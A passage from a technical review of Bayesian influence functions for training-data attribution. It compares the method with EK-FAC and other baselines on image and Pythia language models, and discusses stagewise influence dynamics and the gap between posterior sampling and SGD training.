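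The Bayesian influence function matched EK-FAC, and both consistently beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity. It did slightly better than EK-FAC when few training images were under study and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when there were many. EK-FAC was about five times faster.

The scores varied considerably between seeds, although the methods largely agreed with one another within each seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Another weakness of the test is that the model used to compute influence was trained for eight epochs, but the retrained models were trained for only one. The printed formula for the score also correlates predictions with results across test images within each retrained model, whereas the usual version correlates them across retrained models for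 each test image. If the code follows the printed formula, a method could score well partly by identifying which images are hard.

The method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts:

| Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 |
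| Bayesian influence | 0.110 |

The figure of 0.110 was the best from a wide search over settings. For images, the scores were stable over a broad range of settings once the chains had settled. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampler and expect better samplers to improve the results, but so far the method has done worse here than a baseline that ignores curvature.

The Bayesian method's clearest advantage was speed on larger models. The experiment measured the influence of 400 text sequences on 18 prompts with completions, using Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. Most of the difference in speed came from EK-FAC's initial fit, which used a million texts and took up 41 GiB on disk for the largest model. With many more targets, EK-FAC might be faster overall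 because it could reuse that fit.

They did not run retraining tests on these larger models, so the timings compare speed but not accuracy. The chains may also have been too short. With the plain update rule and their settings, the localization term alone would reduce a displacement in a flat direction by only 31% over a 500-step chain. They did find that a version with adaptive step sizes gave better results over a wider range of settings.

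### Does matching EK-FAC show that higher-order geometry matters?

If the two methods agree because they share a leading term, their agreement provides little evidence about the later terms. We would expect the slight advantage with fewer images if terms of size $1/n^2$ mattered. Kreer and colleagues call this explanation tempting but cannot rule out errors in EK-FAC, which differs from the sampling method in its curvature approximation and damping.

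The comparison with gradient similarity is also ambiguous. With a damping of 50, the classical formula multiplies a gradient's component by 1/50 in a flat direction and by 1/51 in a direction of curvature 1. Unless the network has much steeper directions, the leading term is almost the same as gradient similarity, which scored lower. The difference in scores could come from later terms, a few very steep directions, or the behaviour of the sampler.

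A cleaner test would use the same draws twice, once with the recorded losses and once with their linear approximations around the trained parameters. Any improvement from the recorded losses would then come from their curvature and higher derivatives. Adding the third cumulant would separately test the second-order term in the data weights, which matters because the subsets in the main test left out 30% to 90% of the images.

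The two methods sometimes gave influences opposite signs. For a picture of a lemon, the Bayesian method classified pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC classified them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different resolutions, since oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but not distinguish lemons from oranges.

### Influence that changes during training

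Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, apply the same idea to the course of training. Their starting point is singular learning theory, in which the posterior can switch abruptly from one region of parameters to another as the data accumulate. They call these regions phases. While both have substantial probability, the covariance between two losses has two parts:

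$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U C_U + \pi_V C_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}.$$

Here $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the probabilities of the phases $U$ and $V$, $C_U$ and $C_V$ are the covariances within them, and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$.

Suppose that from the old phase to the new one, the average loss falls from 2 to 1 on example $i$ and from 1.5 to 0.5 on example $j$, and that the covariance within each phase is $-0.1$.

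| Probability of the new phase | Within phases | Between phases | Influence of $i$ on $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $-0.1$ | 0 | $+0.10$ |
| 5% | $-0.1$ | 0.05 | $+0.05$ |
| 50% | $-0.1$ | 0.25 | $-0.15$ |
| 100% | $-0.1$ | 0 | $+0.10$ |

Example $i$ is harmful to $j$ before and after the transition but helpful during it, because both examples favour the new phase.

Near such a transition, a linear prediction works only for small changes. If we ignore the covariance within phases, removing example $i$ at an even split reduces the probability of the new phase from 50% to 27% and raises the expected loss on $j$ by 0.23, close to the first-order prediction of 0.25. Removing ten examples like it raises the loss by 0.5, but the first-order prediction is 2.5. Adding the second-order term does not improve the prediction, because the third cumulant is zero at an even split.

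Lee and colleagues looked for these patterns in a small linear network that learns the features of eight objects. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it once it began to separate mammals from birds.

To check this, they retrained the network without the dog and compared its losses with the original network's throughout training. The differences followed a similar pattern, although the main plot uses the sampling settings that best matched these retraining results. The damped classical influence function showed the same pattern, so the experiment supports the claim that influence changes over time but does not show that the Bayesian version is needed to detect the change.

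In another experiment, they left out the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. This harmed learning about the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000, close to when the measured influence was most negative and most positive.

They also studied how language models learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. In a Pythia-14M model they trained, the normalized covariance between repeated passages in different texts rose sharply as this ability developed. The standard measure of induction began to rise slightly earlier, so influence did not give advance warning.

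To test whether timing mattered, they trained a model with 3 million parameters and gave induction tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps. The extra weight delayed or prevented induction when applied within the first 1,500 steps, but accelerated it when applied after step 4,000. In an unmodified run, the measured influence had already become more favourable by step 4,000. Each window was tested with only one run, so it is hard to know how reliable the effect is.

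### A posterior is not a training run

Both groups use a posterior to describe networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Kreer and colleagues expect their method to predict the results of retraining if retraining approximates Bayesian inference. Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap in their framework is the missing link between stochastic gradient descent and the posterior.

Better sampling would not remove this difference, because in the quartic example even the exact posterior average moves only about a fifth as far as the point reached by a training run that converges.

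The problem is more serious for transitions between phases. In the theory, the peak occurs because the posterior covers both phases. But the sampler starts from one checkpoint, and the localization term pulls it back there. If the phases are far apart, its short chains will rarely visit both, so the estimate will miss the covariance between them. The peaks that Lee and colleagues measured may instead come from changes in the loss around the network as it trains. This would also explain why the damped classical formula, which uses only derivatives at the current parameters, produced a similar pattern.
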